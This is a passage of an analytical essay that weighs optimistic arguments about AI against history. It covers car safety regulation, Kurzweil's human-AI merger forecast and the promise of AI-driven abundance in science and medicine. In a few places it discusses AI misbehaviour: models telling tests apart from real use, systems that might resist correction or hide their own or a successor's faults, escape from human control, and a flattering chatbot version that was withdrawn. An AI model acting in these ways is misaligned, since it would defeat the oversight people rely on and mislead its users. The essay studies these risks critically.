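| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2023 | 40,901 | 1.26 |

The first row is approximate. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, nobody estimated how many miles Americans drove until 1923, and the council's own rate for that year is slightly lower, at 18.65.

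This table gives considerable support to Hoffman and Beato's argument. Between 1923 and 1966, with no federal safety law, the death rate fell by 74%, or about 3% a year. Between 1966 and 2023 it fell by 77%, but more slowly, at roughly 2.5% a year. Competition between manufacturers doesn't explain all of the early fall, however, because the same decades brought better roads, traffic lights and driving tests.

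Supporters of regulation can point out that the road death rate, which had stopped falling, rose by 6% in the seven years before the 1966 law and fell by 24% in the seven years after it. That fall came before the oil crisis made Americans drive more slowly. Ditlow calculates that at the 1966 rate, 167,956 people would have died in crashes in 2014, instead of 32,675. This overstates the law's effect, because it credits the law with every later improvement. The same method would make the unregulated years look just as good, since at the 1923 rate about 195,000 people would have died in 1966.

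A better estimate comes from the federal safety agency, which worked out the effect of each device separately. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) puts the total at 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them by seat belts. The agency left out road improvements and efforts to change how people drive. Its total still doesn't measure the effect of regulation exactly, since manufacturers might have fitted some of the devices anyway. The effect of seat belts also depended on enforcement as well as installation. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* reports that belts went from saving 800 lives a year to 6,000 once states let the police fine people for not wearing them.

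Competition produced the electric starter but not the seat belt because drivers benefited from the starter every day. A collapsible steering column helps only in a crash, and a salesman who praises it reminds the customer that one could happen. Streetsblog California's *The U.S. Made Cars Safer* (2015) says manufacturers resisted such features because selling them seemed to be an admission that driving was dangerous. The manufacturers didn't lack the knowledge. Nader (2021), in *Unsafe at Any Speed 55th Anniversary Auto Safety Report 2021*, recalls that before the law an executive at the insurer Liberty Mutual fitted a Chevrolet with seat belts, a padded dashboard, stronger door latches and a collapsible steering column, then sent the design round, which made the car companies indignant.

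Measuring road deaths per mile suits both sides, because it makes the improvement look large. *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that deaths have fallen 64% per mile since 1975 but only 44% per head of population. The fall per head is smaller because people drive further than they used to. More Americans died on the roads in 2023 than in 1961.

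Hoffman accepts much of this. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that gradual release worked for cars and "didn't mean no regulation". The history of the car fits that position well, provided somebody makes the manufacturers fix what customers won't pay for. It also shows the harm that waiting to regulate can do, since Ditlow counts more than 1.6 million deaths on American roads before the law came in.

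Past scares also include the auto industry's fears of safety rules. The Cry Wolf Project's *Auto Safety* collects complaints about these rules, including one that safety had "really killed all of our business". If old false alarms discredit new ones, they should also discredit warnings that regulation will stifle AI. Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) draws this conclusion and asks those who trust the market to explain why this time is different.

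### Cases missing from the list

People still use and mostly like printing, telephones and cars. An invention that turned out so badly that people abandoned it is less likely to come to mind. Hoffman told an interviewer, in The Public's Radio's *The tech bro who wasn't on Trump's inauguration stage*, that he and Beato asked an AI how a historian of technology would criticise their passages on printing, cars and mainframe computers, and whether they had missed anything. That was a sensible check on each story, but it doesn't show whether they chose the right ones.

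Any fair list of past technology scares should include leaded petrol. Charles Kettering, who developed the electric starter, also ran the General Motors laboratory where Thomas Midgley found in 1921 that adding lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and the next year public-health experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. The experts were right, but American drivers could still buy leaded petrol for their cars until 1996. Kurzweil himself says that lead from exhausts and paint harmed children's cognitive development. Competition gave the companies little reason to stop, because drivers got a smoother engine while everybody breathed the lead.

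Asbestos is similar. A British factory inspector reported the harm its dust did to workers in 1898, and Britain banned the last type a century later. In both cases the early warnings were correct, the damage was slow and hard to see, and the companies had money at stake.

Nuclear weapons are harder to classify. No country has used one in war since 1945, so an optimist might call the danger manageable. But governments have managed it with treaties, inspections and tight control of uranium, which is nearly the opposite of giving everyone hands-on access. Social media may be too recent to judge, and researchers still disagree about the size of its effect on mental health. In a review of Kurzweil, the blogger Daniel Smith asks how that effect fits a story of steady progress.

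Selinger and Cahn, in *Move Slow and Upgrade*, offer further cases, such as the Titan submersible, which imploded in 2023 after its builder had ignored warnings that it would kill people. They suggest that such cases get left out because history books compress the past and teach students that innovators drive it. Their own examples are selected too. A proper test would list every technology that serious people feared when it was new, and only then look up what happened. None of the optimistic authors has tried this, and it would be difficult because somebody has to decide which fears were serious.

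### A danger that can occur only once

Even if the list were fair and every technology on it had turned out well, it would offer limited reassurance about AI. The mathematician Laplace proposed a rule for someone who starts with no idea how likely a failure is. After *n* successes and no failures, the chance that the next attempt fails is 1/(*n* + 2). By this rule, Hoffman and Beato's five inventions would leave a one-in-seven chance that the sixth goes badly, and a hundred inventions would leave about a 1% chance for the next. The rule is crude, and anyone who understands a particular technology can do better. But a 1% chance of failure, though small for an ordinary product, is alarming if failure means human extinction.

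A record of survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the chance of a nuclear war that ended civilisation had been 0.1% a year since 1945, the chance of avoiding one until now would have been 92%. At 1% a year, it would still have been 45%. Eighty years without such a war therefore favour the lower figure by only about two to one. Historians would also find a record of survival whether the risk was tiny or they were lucky, because such a war would have left nobody to record it.

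Engineers could learn from car crashes because there were many of them, but if a superintelligence escaped human control for good, they would have no second attempt at controlling it.

### Does AI belong with the printing press?

Kurzweil, in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, places AI in a line of tools that began when an early human picked up a stick to reach a higher branch. He says AI is "not an alien invasion" because it comes from us and will reflect our humanity. That may be true of AI's origins, but people worry about what it will do. Sticks and cars don't set their own goals, whereas Hoffman himself, in his talk to the Council on Foreign Relations, described AGI as an agent that can do so and can carry a task from beginning to end.

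AI's prospects look good if we class it with past inventions, but much worse if we class it as a new and more capable kind of agent, given how other animals have fared since humans spread across the world. Both comparisons have some merit, and we can't tell from history which is right.

Hoffman and Beato fairly report the objection that AI may soon act on its own, against human intentions. They answer that science fiction has shaped people's worst visions of the future, and that prediction is hard for everyone. In the early 1960s, pessimists expected permanent mass unemployment and optimists expected flying cars, and neither arrived. The difficulty of prediction is a good reason for modesty, but it weakens confident hope as much as confident fear.

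The better reply to the claim that AI is different is that every generation thinks its own technology is the exception. Printing was unlike copying by hand, and mainframes were unlike filing cabinets, yet people adapted to both. People who say "this time is different" have usually been wrong about what follows, so it is reasonable to ask them to support the claim. But physicists were right in 1945 when they said the atomic bomb was unlike earlier weapons.

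Evidence about how AI systems behave as they become more capable would settle whether the comparison with past technologies holds. If developers could consistently predict how a new model would act in situations they had not tested, AI would look more like the car, where engineers learned something from each crash that they could apply to the next model. The comparison would also be stronger if AI systems reliably accepted correction when they had a real chance to avoid it. It would fail if more capable systems developed new kinds of faults that earlier repairs didn't fix, or if they tried to keep people from changing them.

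Some evidence already counts against the comparison with past technologies, because AI models can increasingly tell a test from real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars also detected inspections and cut their emissions during them, but engineers had programmed them to do so. Good behaviour in today's models is evidence for the optimists, though it weakens as models move further beyond what people have tested. We would learn much more from a single system that seriously resisted its makers, provided they could still stop it.

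## Why does Ray Kurzweil think merging with AI will keep people safe?

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (June 2024), Ray Kurzweil, who has worked on AI since the 1960s and is now at Google, forecasts that people will connect their brains to AI and think with it. He expects that, as a result, it will make no sense to call AI a rival by about 2045. People who fear that a superintelligence would resist its makers usually imagine it as separate from them. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* describes Kurzweil's career as an attempt to correct the picture of AI in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, where the computer HAL 9000 turns on its crew.

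### From cheap computing to a shared mind

Kurzweil's argument begins with the falling price of computing. When he wrote the book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. He attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns: engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so progress speeds up. He traces the trend back to the electromechanical machines of the 1880s, and he expects some new technology to continue it when transistors can't shrink any further.

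He puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. Eighteen years contain 13.5 such periods, which gives a growth of about 11,600 times, close to his own figure. This is what happens if the same rate continues:

| Year | Doublings since 2005 | Computing power per dollar (2005 = 1) | Stage in Kurzweil's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0 | 1 | He publishes *The Singularity Is Near* |
| 2023 | 13.5 | About 11,600 | He is finishing the sequel |
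| 2029 | 18 | About 262,000 | AI matches people |
| 2037 | 24 | About 17 million | Human thought is becoming mostly artificial |
| 2045 | 30 | About 1.1 billion | The Singularity |

The last row may explain why Kurzweil has spoken of multiplying human intelligence "a billion fold", a phrase that *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes. In the new book he writes of "many millions-fold". But the curve measures computing power, and doubling a computer's power doesn't make it twice as clever. Kurzweil connects computing power to intelligence through the history of neural networks. Researchers had the basic idea by the 1960s but lacked the computing power to make it work, and the networks improved quickly once computing became cheap enough.

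Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029, a date he first gave in 1999. He predicts that during the 2030s, devices will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. Surgeons already implant electrodes, but he hopes to avoid surgery by sending billions of tiny robots through the bloodstream. He thinks the artificial part of a person's mind will then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and AI will be "an extension of ourselves". He expects the change by 2045 to be so great that we can't now imagine life afterwards, which is why he borrowed the word "singularity" from physics.

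### Four dangers on the way

Kurzweil doesn't think people are certain to reach a merger with AI. According to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, his chapter on peril covers nuclear weapons, engineered disease, nanotechnology and AI, and he proposes AI as part of the defence against each of the first three.

The world has about 9,440 active nuclear warheads, down from 64,449 in 1986. Kurzweil thinks AI could improve the systems that command them, so that a faulty sensor is less likely to start a war. The Cato reviewer objects that he ignores the chance that an AI might start one. This objection is a little unfair. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an essay he adapted from the book for *Time*, Kurzweil (2024) asks how much freedom an AI should have if people order it to stop an incoming nuclear attack. He points out that a system able to do this could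 also be used to attack, but he doesn't answer the question.

Kurzweil proposes countering engineered diseases by developing vaccines faster. Laboratories could read the genes of a new virus in about a day, and AI could then quickly design a vaccine. Testing the vaccine would still take time, though. Sam Kean, reviewing the book in The American Scholar, notes that a drug that looks good on a computer still needs testing on living creatures.

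Nanotechnology means building materials and machines molecule by molecule. The feared disaster is "gray goo", tiny robots that copy themselves without limit. Kurzweil wants a worldwide immune system of defensive robots, known as "blue goo", to destroy them. This system would have to be in place first, because a robot that could copy itself every hour would become about 17 million in a day, and defenders who started a day late would have very little chance.

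Kurzweil divides the danger from AI into three kinds, using terms common among safety researchers. Misuse occurs when an AI does what its operators want and they want to hurt people. Outer misalignment occurs when well-meaning developers give the AI the wrong goal. For example, a company might tell an AI to shorten customers' phone calls and find that it hangs up on them. Inner misalignment occurs when the AI learns undesirable behaviour while being trained towards a goal, even a good one. An AI that practises on mazes where the exit is always green may learn to look for green things instead of exits.

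Kurzweil's main guide to safe development is the Asilomar AI Principles, from a 2017 conference he attended. Under one of them, people should be able to find out why an AI caused harm. Kurzweil thinks this is important but won't be enough, because people will be unable to understand most of a superintelligence's decisions even if it explains them. He compares it to a Go program so good that the best human player couldn't fully understand its explanation of its own moves. He considers "eliciting latent knowledge" a promising line of technical research. Its goal is to make an AI report everything relevant that it knows, when it might otherwise tell people what they want to hear.

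Kurzweil also admits that military powers have strong reasons to race towards superintelligence and may neglect safety. He still calls himself "cautiously optimistic", for three reasons. Governments have started to act, through measures such as the European Union's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries promised to put safety first. He also says AI will strengthen defence as well as attack. Finally, he recalls that most people around him thought nuclear war almost inevitable when he was growing up, yet it hasn't happened. This last reason is the weakest, because surviving a danger so far is poor evidence of being safe from it.

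### The years between 2029 and 2045

Even if all of Kurzweil's dates are right, a superintelligence could exist for years before most people had any connection to it. He expects AI to match people in 2029 and the merger to be complete in 2045. The computing power a dollar buys would double twelve times in between, increasing about 4,000-fold. The New Republic also quotes his forecast that "cutting humans out of the loop of AI development" will make progress much faster.

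The merger also depends on superintelligence, because Kurzweil expects engineers to design the brain connections "aided by superhuman AI". People would therefore have to trust the AI before they merged with it. If it were misaligned, helping to design something that goes inside their heads would give it an excellent opportunity to harm them.

So merging can't protect people in the years when they would need it most. They would have to rely on the other proposals in the chapter on peril, such as alignment research, laws and defensive AI, none of which requires a brain implant.

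A good defense of Kurzweil starts from his view that the merger will be gradual. He says that we are "already a human-machine civilization", and he expects the first brain connections in the 2030s, well before 2045. An AI that had only just reached human level might still be weak enough to correct, and it could help researchers check the next one. People would use the AI of 2030 to control the AI of 2031, and so on, with brain connections making the work easier as they improved. This argument is better than the claim that AI will be part of us, but it works only if each system reports honestly on the next. An AI that hid its own faults might also hide its successor's. Kurzweil's optimism therefore depends more on research like eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to get AI systems to report what they know, than on nanorobots.

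### Who makes the decisions in a merged mind?

According to Kurzweil, brain cells work at several hundred cycles a second and digital chips at several billion, which makes the chips roughly ten million times faster. This comparison overstates the chips' advantage, because billions of brain cells work at the same time. But if the artificial part of a mind also has thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, it will do nearly all the thinking, and it isn't obvious why the biological part would stay in control.

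In his essay, Kurzweil expects human thought to be largely artificial by the late 2030s and asks where human decision-making will be then. He concludes that we should stop relying on the distinction between humans and AI, and work on making AI systems safe and aligned. This is a major concession, because researchers then have to solve the alignment problem before merging can keep people safe. A merger may well be safe if the artificial part of the mind shares the person's values, but otherwise the person has a misaligned AI connected to their brain.

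The structure of the brain provides a better defence of his view. Kurzweil describes the connection as adding layers to the neocortex. In our ancestors, the neocortex expanded around older parts of the brain that deal with drives and emotions such as hunger and fear. It is capable of much more complex thought than those parts, yet we often use it to meet the needs they create, as when we plan dinner. Artificial layers might serve the whole brain in the same way, especially if they grew slowly and learned from the person's own life.

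The comparison has limits. The neocortex sometimes overrules the older parts of the brain, as when someone goes on hunger strike. The old and new parts also evolved together in one body, and neither can live without the other. But an artificial layer would run on someone else's computers and could keep working after the person died.

Kean doubts that a brain and a computer could think together. He takes an example from Kurzweil's book, the IBM computer Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Asked to name an elected body with 736 members, Watson correctly chose the European Parliament, but its third guess was "universal suffrage". Kurzweil calls this kind of cognition alien, and Kean asks whether connecting it to a brain would produce anything but a jumble. Software could perhaps translate between the two, much as a chatbot turns its calculations into English,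 but a person who received only the translated conclusions would be taking advice from a machine rather than merging with it.

Even if people merged perfectly with AI, an army or a company could still run AI systems that were not merged with anyone, and would have a reason to do so if human involvement slowed the systems down. Merged people might be able to monitor these systems if they had access to equally powerful ones. Merging also would not address misuse. Kurzweil accepts that the technology will enhance people's intelligence "regardless of our values", so terrorists who merged with AI would become more intelligent too.

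### "But which of us?"

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made one of the best objections to the merger argument nearly two decades before the new book. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) liked the first book but was puzzled that it described dangers from genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail and hardly any from AI. Kurzweil had argued there that AI would reflect our values "because it will be us". Hibbard asked, "But which of us?" He expected it to be the rich and powerful, with everyone else following if the rich and powerful allowed it. He thought that without regulation, the gap in intelligence between some people and others could become wider than the gap between people and their pets.

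Hibbard added that nuclear weapons also belong to "us", and that nobody takes this as a reason to leave them to the market. Kurzweil had just co-written a newspaper article arguing against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Hibbard wanted the same caution for AI, which he considered more dangerous than nuclear weapons or the virus.

The sequel answers part of this complaint. Its chapter on peril now discusses AI separately, and Kurzweil welcomes some regulation, though he warns that early rules will contain mistakes. He has also changed his view of technical safety work, or at least his tone. In 2005 he wrote that no purely technical strategy could succeed against a dangerous AI, because a greater intelligence would always get round a lesser one's precautions. Hibbard replied that developers should build AI that doesn't want to get round them. Kurzweil's support for alignment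 research in 2024 is close to that position.

But he repeats the old claim almost word for word, writing that AI will reflect our values because "in an important sense" it will be us. In support, he argues that each step towards superintelligence has to win acceptance in the market, which gives developers a reason to make AI beneficial. Market acceptance is at best a partial test of whether a system is good for people, since the flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had done well with the users who tried it.

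Kurzweil comes closest to an answer when he hopes for a world where AI's powers are "broadly distributed". In *The Spectator*, Honigmann says the book's optimistic case fails on this point and calls Kurzweil "a master of all sciences except politics". Kurzweil dismisses the idea that the wealthy would hoard the benefits, and Honigmann asks whether he has ever met any wealthy people. Honigmann also complains that Kurzweil responds to 3D-printed guns that scanners can't detect by calling for a thoughtful look at current regulations. In a *New York Times* review reprinted in *New Book* (2024), Nathaniel Rich quotes a similar assurance, "society will adapt", and says that optimism taken this far becomes fatalism.

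The New Republic's reviewer thinks Kurzweil isn't suspicious enough of governments and companies. Meta once worked on a device to translate brain waves into language, and a prototype could predict with 97% accuracy the words people were thinking. Kurzweil was mainly disappointed that the company had stopped. His lack of suspicion matters because, after the merger, whoever runs the cloud computers would run most of each customer's mind, and might be able to read it, change it, or cut it off if the customer stopped paying.

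Cato's reviewer largely shares Kurzweil's support for innovation without prior approval, so his doubts carry some weight. He worries that this attitude may be naive, and that Kurzweil fails to see how governments could use AI to watch and censor their own people. Distributing AI broadly would help protect people from both governments and companies, but it would also give powerful AI to more people who want to misuse it. Kurzweil doesn't explain how to get that protection without increasing the risk of misuse.

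### Kurzweil's forecasts in 2026

Kurzweil's critics have often been wrong about the pace of AI, as he points out. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of MIT estimated that it would take at least two decades for computers to be able to describe the content of an image. Google unveiled a program that could do it the following month. AI experts surveyed in 2018 expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. By May 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus agreed with Kurzweil's date of 2029, and they later moved their estimate to as early as 2026. Kurzweil's wider record is harder to judge, because the 86% accuracy rate he reported in 2010 came from his own review of his predictions.

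Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2002 he bet on it against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that the stake is $20,000. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange typed messages with people and a computer and try to tell which is which.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out strict rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, 24 hours in total. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

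Computers can already pass easier versions of the test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, asked judges to chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. A two-hour test would give judges far more chances to spot the program. When people announced in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test, Kurzweil was unimpressed and said he expected many more dubious claims. He is still likely to win. Metaculus forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, give him an 85% chance.

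The rules of the bet define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, either from outside or through a neural implant. This is awkward for Kurzweil because, to win, he must rely on the distinction between people and AI that he calls "unstable" in his essay on peril.

Broader evidence also favours people who expected rapid progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Many people accused Todd himself of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but his own figures for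 what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 also proved too low.

Forecasters haven't always done so badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for AI's score at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The actual score was 40.7%. On a test of computer hacking, however, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

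Predicting how fast AI will advance takes a different skill from predicting whether it will be safe. Kurzweil could forecast cheaper computing because he had decades of prices to plot. He has no similar data on how well people control machines cleverer than themselves, because nobody has yet had to do it. We can use Todd's scores to decide whose forecasts of pace to trust, but someone who forecasts pace very well may still be wrong about where AI is heading.

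The merger also depends on brain-computer interfaces, which are developing at their own pace. Elon Musk's Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024 and had twelve users by September 2025. The device has 1,024 electrodes and lets paralysed people control a computer by thinking. In a Stanford trial published in 2023, a woman who could no longer speak clearly produced 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. These devices are valuable to the people who need them, but they mostly carry signals out of the brain, and slowly. Kurzweil's merger would require fast signals in both directions, in healthy people.

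Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that simple brain connections would affect daily life as much as smartphones within about a decade, so his prediction isn't due until the mid-2030s. But software can improve in weeks, while implants need surgeons, volunteers and regulatory approval. If Todd is right that AI keeps arriving sooner than people expect, and implants arrive on time or late, people will live with superhuman AI for even longer before they can merge with it.

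## How is AI supposed to bring abundance?

The optimists promise abundance more often than Kurzweil's merger. They mean a world in which AI has made goods, energy, medicine and knowledge so cheap that hardly anyone goes without them. The price of most things covers labour, energy, materials and the effort of working out how to make them. If AI does the working out and robots do much of the labour, prices should fall, and further still if AI also finds cheaper ways to produce energy. This process starts with discovery, so the promise depends on how much AI can speed up science.

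### Exponential technology

Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions, and the journalist Steven Kotler made this case in *Abundance* (2012), ten years before ChatGPT. They picked ten technologies, including AI, robotics and biotechnology, and predicted that these would soon let humanity meet everyone's basic needs. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's *Abundance* (2025) has the same title but is mainly about housing, energy and government.

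In *We Are as Gods*, Diamandis and Kotler say that their prediction is coming true, based on what they call exponential technologies, which regularly double in performance while their price drops. The standard example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Once engineers can express a technology in computer code, it improves along with the chips, and a product that combines several such technologies improves even faster.

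Some of their numbers are wrong. They write that growth in computing power rose to tenfold a year between 2012 and 2022, which would mean ten-billion-fold growth over the decade. The sixteen-month doubling time given by Kurzweil, who endorsed the book, implies only about 180-fold growth in computing power per dollar over the same period. Companies did put far more computing into their largest AI models in those years, but largely by buying more chips, which doesn't make computing cheaper.

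Diamandis and Kotler's best example is an implant for people blinded by macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. A chip two millimetres wide, with nearly 400 light-powered pixels, replaces the cells that the disease has destroyed. In a trial with 32 people, average eyesight improved from 20/450 to 20/160, which is still poor but better than the American threshold for legal blindness. Implanting the chip takes about 80 minutes. They expect nearly three million people to be blind from the disease by 2040. Treating one eye per person would take about four million hours of surgery, and although the chips may get cheaper every year, the number of surgeons won't double every sixteen months.

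### A century of medicine in ten years

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the promise of abundance a timetable and a more careful argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it might arrive as early as 2026. In the five to ten years after that, he expects biology and medicine to advance as far as human scientists would have taken them in 50 to 100 years. He thinks this could prevent nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

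Amodei argues that a superintelligence would not transform the world in days, because progress also depends on things other than intelligence. Cells grow at their own speed, physicists need data to choose between theories, and laws and habits slow things down. He compares the problem to an air force that is short of planes, which gains little by hiring more pilots. To predict what AI will do for a field, we have to ask how much a shortage of intelligence is holding it back.

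He thinks the shortage is severe in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. His favourite example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many such discoveries don't depend on one another, so millions of AI researchers could pursue them at once.

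The CRISPR example is persuasive, but Amodei chose it knowing that the idea had worked. In 1990, a very clever AI might have proposed it alongside many other ideas that seemed just as good, and biologists would have needed experiments to find out which worked.

Socher makes a bolder forecast in *The Eureka Machine*. He expects the same tenfold acceleration for science in general, and within the next decade instead of the decade after powerful AI arrives. He argues that although researchers publish more papers than ever, progress is slowing because each of them knows a narrower field. He expects AI to reverse this by connecting the stages of research, from hypothesis to experiment and from data to theory. He also expects simulated life-forms that are accurate down to the parts of a cell. If he is right about that, biologists could run many experiments on a computer, which would remove much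 of the delay that worries Amodei.

### The half that stays slow

Suppose a research project takes two years. Scientists spend one year's worth of time on desk work, such as reading, planning, analysing and writing, and the other year growing cells and waiting for results. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, it takes about five weeks, but the laboratory work still takes a year. The project then takes about 57 weeks instead of 104, which is about 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did the desk work instantly, the project would be only twice as fast.

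If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall gain if AI is ten times faster | Overall gain if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

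To fit a century of progress into a decade, research has to run ten times faster. If nothing else changed, AI would have to do at least 90% of the work instantly.

Optimists reply, with good reason, that AI can also reduce the slow part. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where experiments set the pace, AI can compare earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale no person could manage, and so help design a better next experiment. If better planning halved the laboratory work in the two-year project, the whole project would run about 3.3 times faster. Amodei also expects AI to find ways around the obstacles over time, for example by developing cell tests to replace animal tests.

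The formula also describes a single project, but a field can run many at once. If thinking becomes almost free, scientists could start ten times as many projects, each still taking a year in the laboratory, and make ten times as many discoveries a year. They would need ten times as many laboratories, though, and AI has not yet made those cheap.

### Proofs and proteins

Early evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research by a useful amount for such a new technology, but by far less than tenfold. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. In a 40-hour week, that means doing the same work about 1.2 times as fast.

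In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25% had a smaller one. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent the equivalent of more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The researchers recruited their sample through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI, so the true time savings could be smaller.

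AI companies' own studies are consistent with this. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions with its chatbot. According to a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, scientists mostly used Claude to analyse data and to write, and hardly at all for physical tasks. Anthropic's economists estimated that today's AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI took over every step that isn't physical, output in those fields could rise 15 or 16 times, more than Socher needs. These figures are for fields with little laboratory work, and the economists present them as scenarios, not forecasts.

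Mathematics has almost none, and AI has advanced there at the speed the optimists promised. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture implies that good approximate answers to many practical problems are extremely hard to compute. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that in December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

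OpenAI supported the October and December results with versions written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. An AI can propose a proof, learn within moments that it fails, and keep trying. A person still has to confirm that Lean has checked the statement mathematicians care about, but that takes much less work than finding the proof. Biology has no equivalent of Lean. Codreanu told Hall that when AI predicts what a protein does, somebody has to make the protein and test it in a living system. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told him that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

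These results are strong evidence for one half of the abundance argument. Amodei's definition of powerful AI included proving unsolved theorems, and AI was able to do so within about two years of his essay. The results are much weaker evidence about medicine. A simulated cell of the kind Socher expects wouldn't be enough to change that, because biologists would have to check it against real cells before they trusted it.

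Science also needs people who can tell which results matter. The physicist Matthew Schwartz built a set of AI tools for exact calculation and let Claude look for uses in other fields. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), he says the connections Claude found to ecology and population genetics were often correct but of little scientific interest, until specialists steered it towards better questions. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a related problem across published research, where scientists who use AI have more impact individually but science as a whole concentrates on fewer topics.

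### Who gets the benefits?

AI could make things very cheap to produce without everyone being able to afford them. A company with a patent can charge thousands of dollars for a pill that costs one dollar to make. People also need an income. If half of a family's spending goes on things AI makes ten times cheaper, and the other half on rent and other costs that stay the same, the family's old way of life will cost 55% of what it did. If AI has also halved their wages, they will be slightly worse off.

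Amodei says it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched wealthy countries and did little for poor ones. He expects about half of the health benefits to reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, but he is less confident about economic growth. His "dream scenario" is for developing economies to grow by 20% a year. Ignoring population growth, that would raise GDP per person in sub-Saharan Africa from the $2,000 he gives to about $12,400 after ten years, close to China's level when he wrote. Within rich countries, he expects markets to lower prices, as they did for mobile phones, and voters to demand access. But he thinks AI may eventually become so cheap and capable that most people can't earn a living by working. He has no clear answer to this, though he suggests a universal basic income might be a small part of one.

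Zack Kass gives part of a chapter of *The Next Renaissance* to what he calls the distribution problem. In an interview for McKinsey's *Author Talks*, he says that if people automate a great deal of work, the result will be an incredible boom, and people will then have to work out how to share the gains. He worries more about uneven automation, where politicians protect some jobs and let others disappear, and he expects the next 20 years to be the hardest. He thinks losing a job to AI will hurt people's sense of identity more than their finances.

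Kass's own account of the Middle Ages points to a bigger problem. He explains that the Black Death killed nearly half of Europe's population, so the surviving peasants could demand higher wages and more freedom, and a middle class grew up in the towns. Workers gained because labour had become scarce. AI would add millions of tireless workers, which by the same reasoning should weaken people's bargaining power.

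Diamandis and Kotler say that exponential technology has already raised incomes and improved access to food, energy and healthcare. Kass's figures partly support this, since the share of people in extreme poverty has fallen from one in four to fewer than one in ten in two decades. But hundreds of millions of people still lack things that the world has long known how to make.

### Abundance and catastrophe

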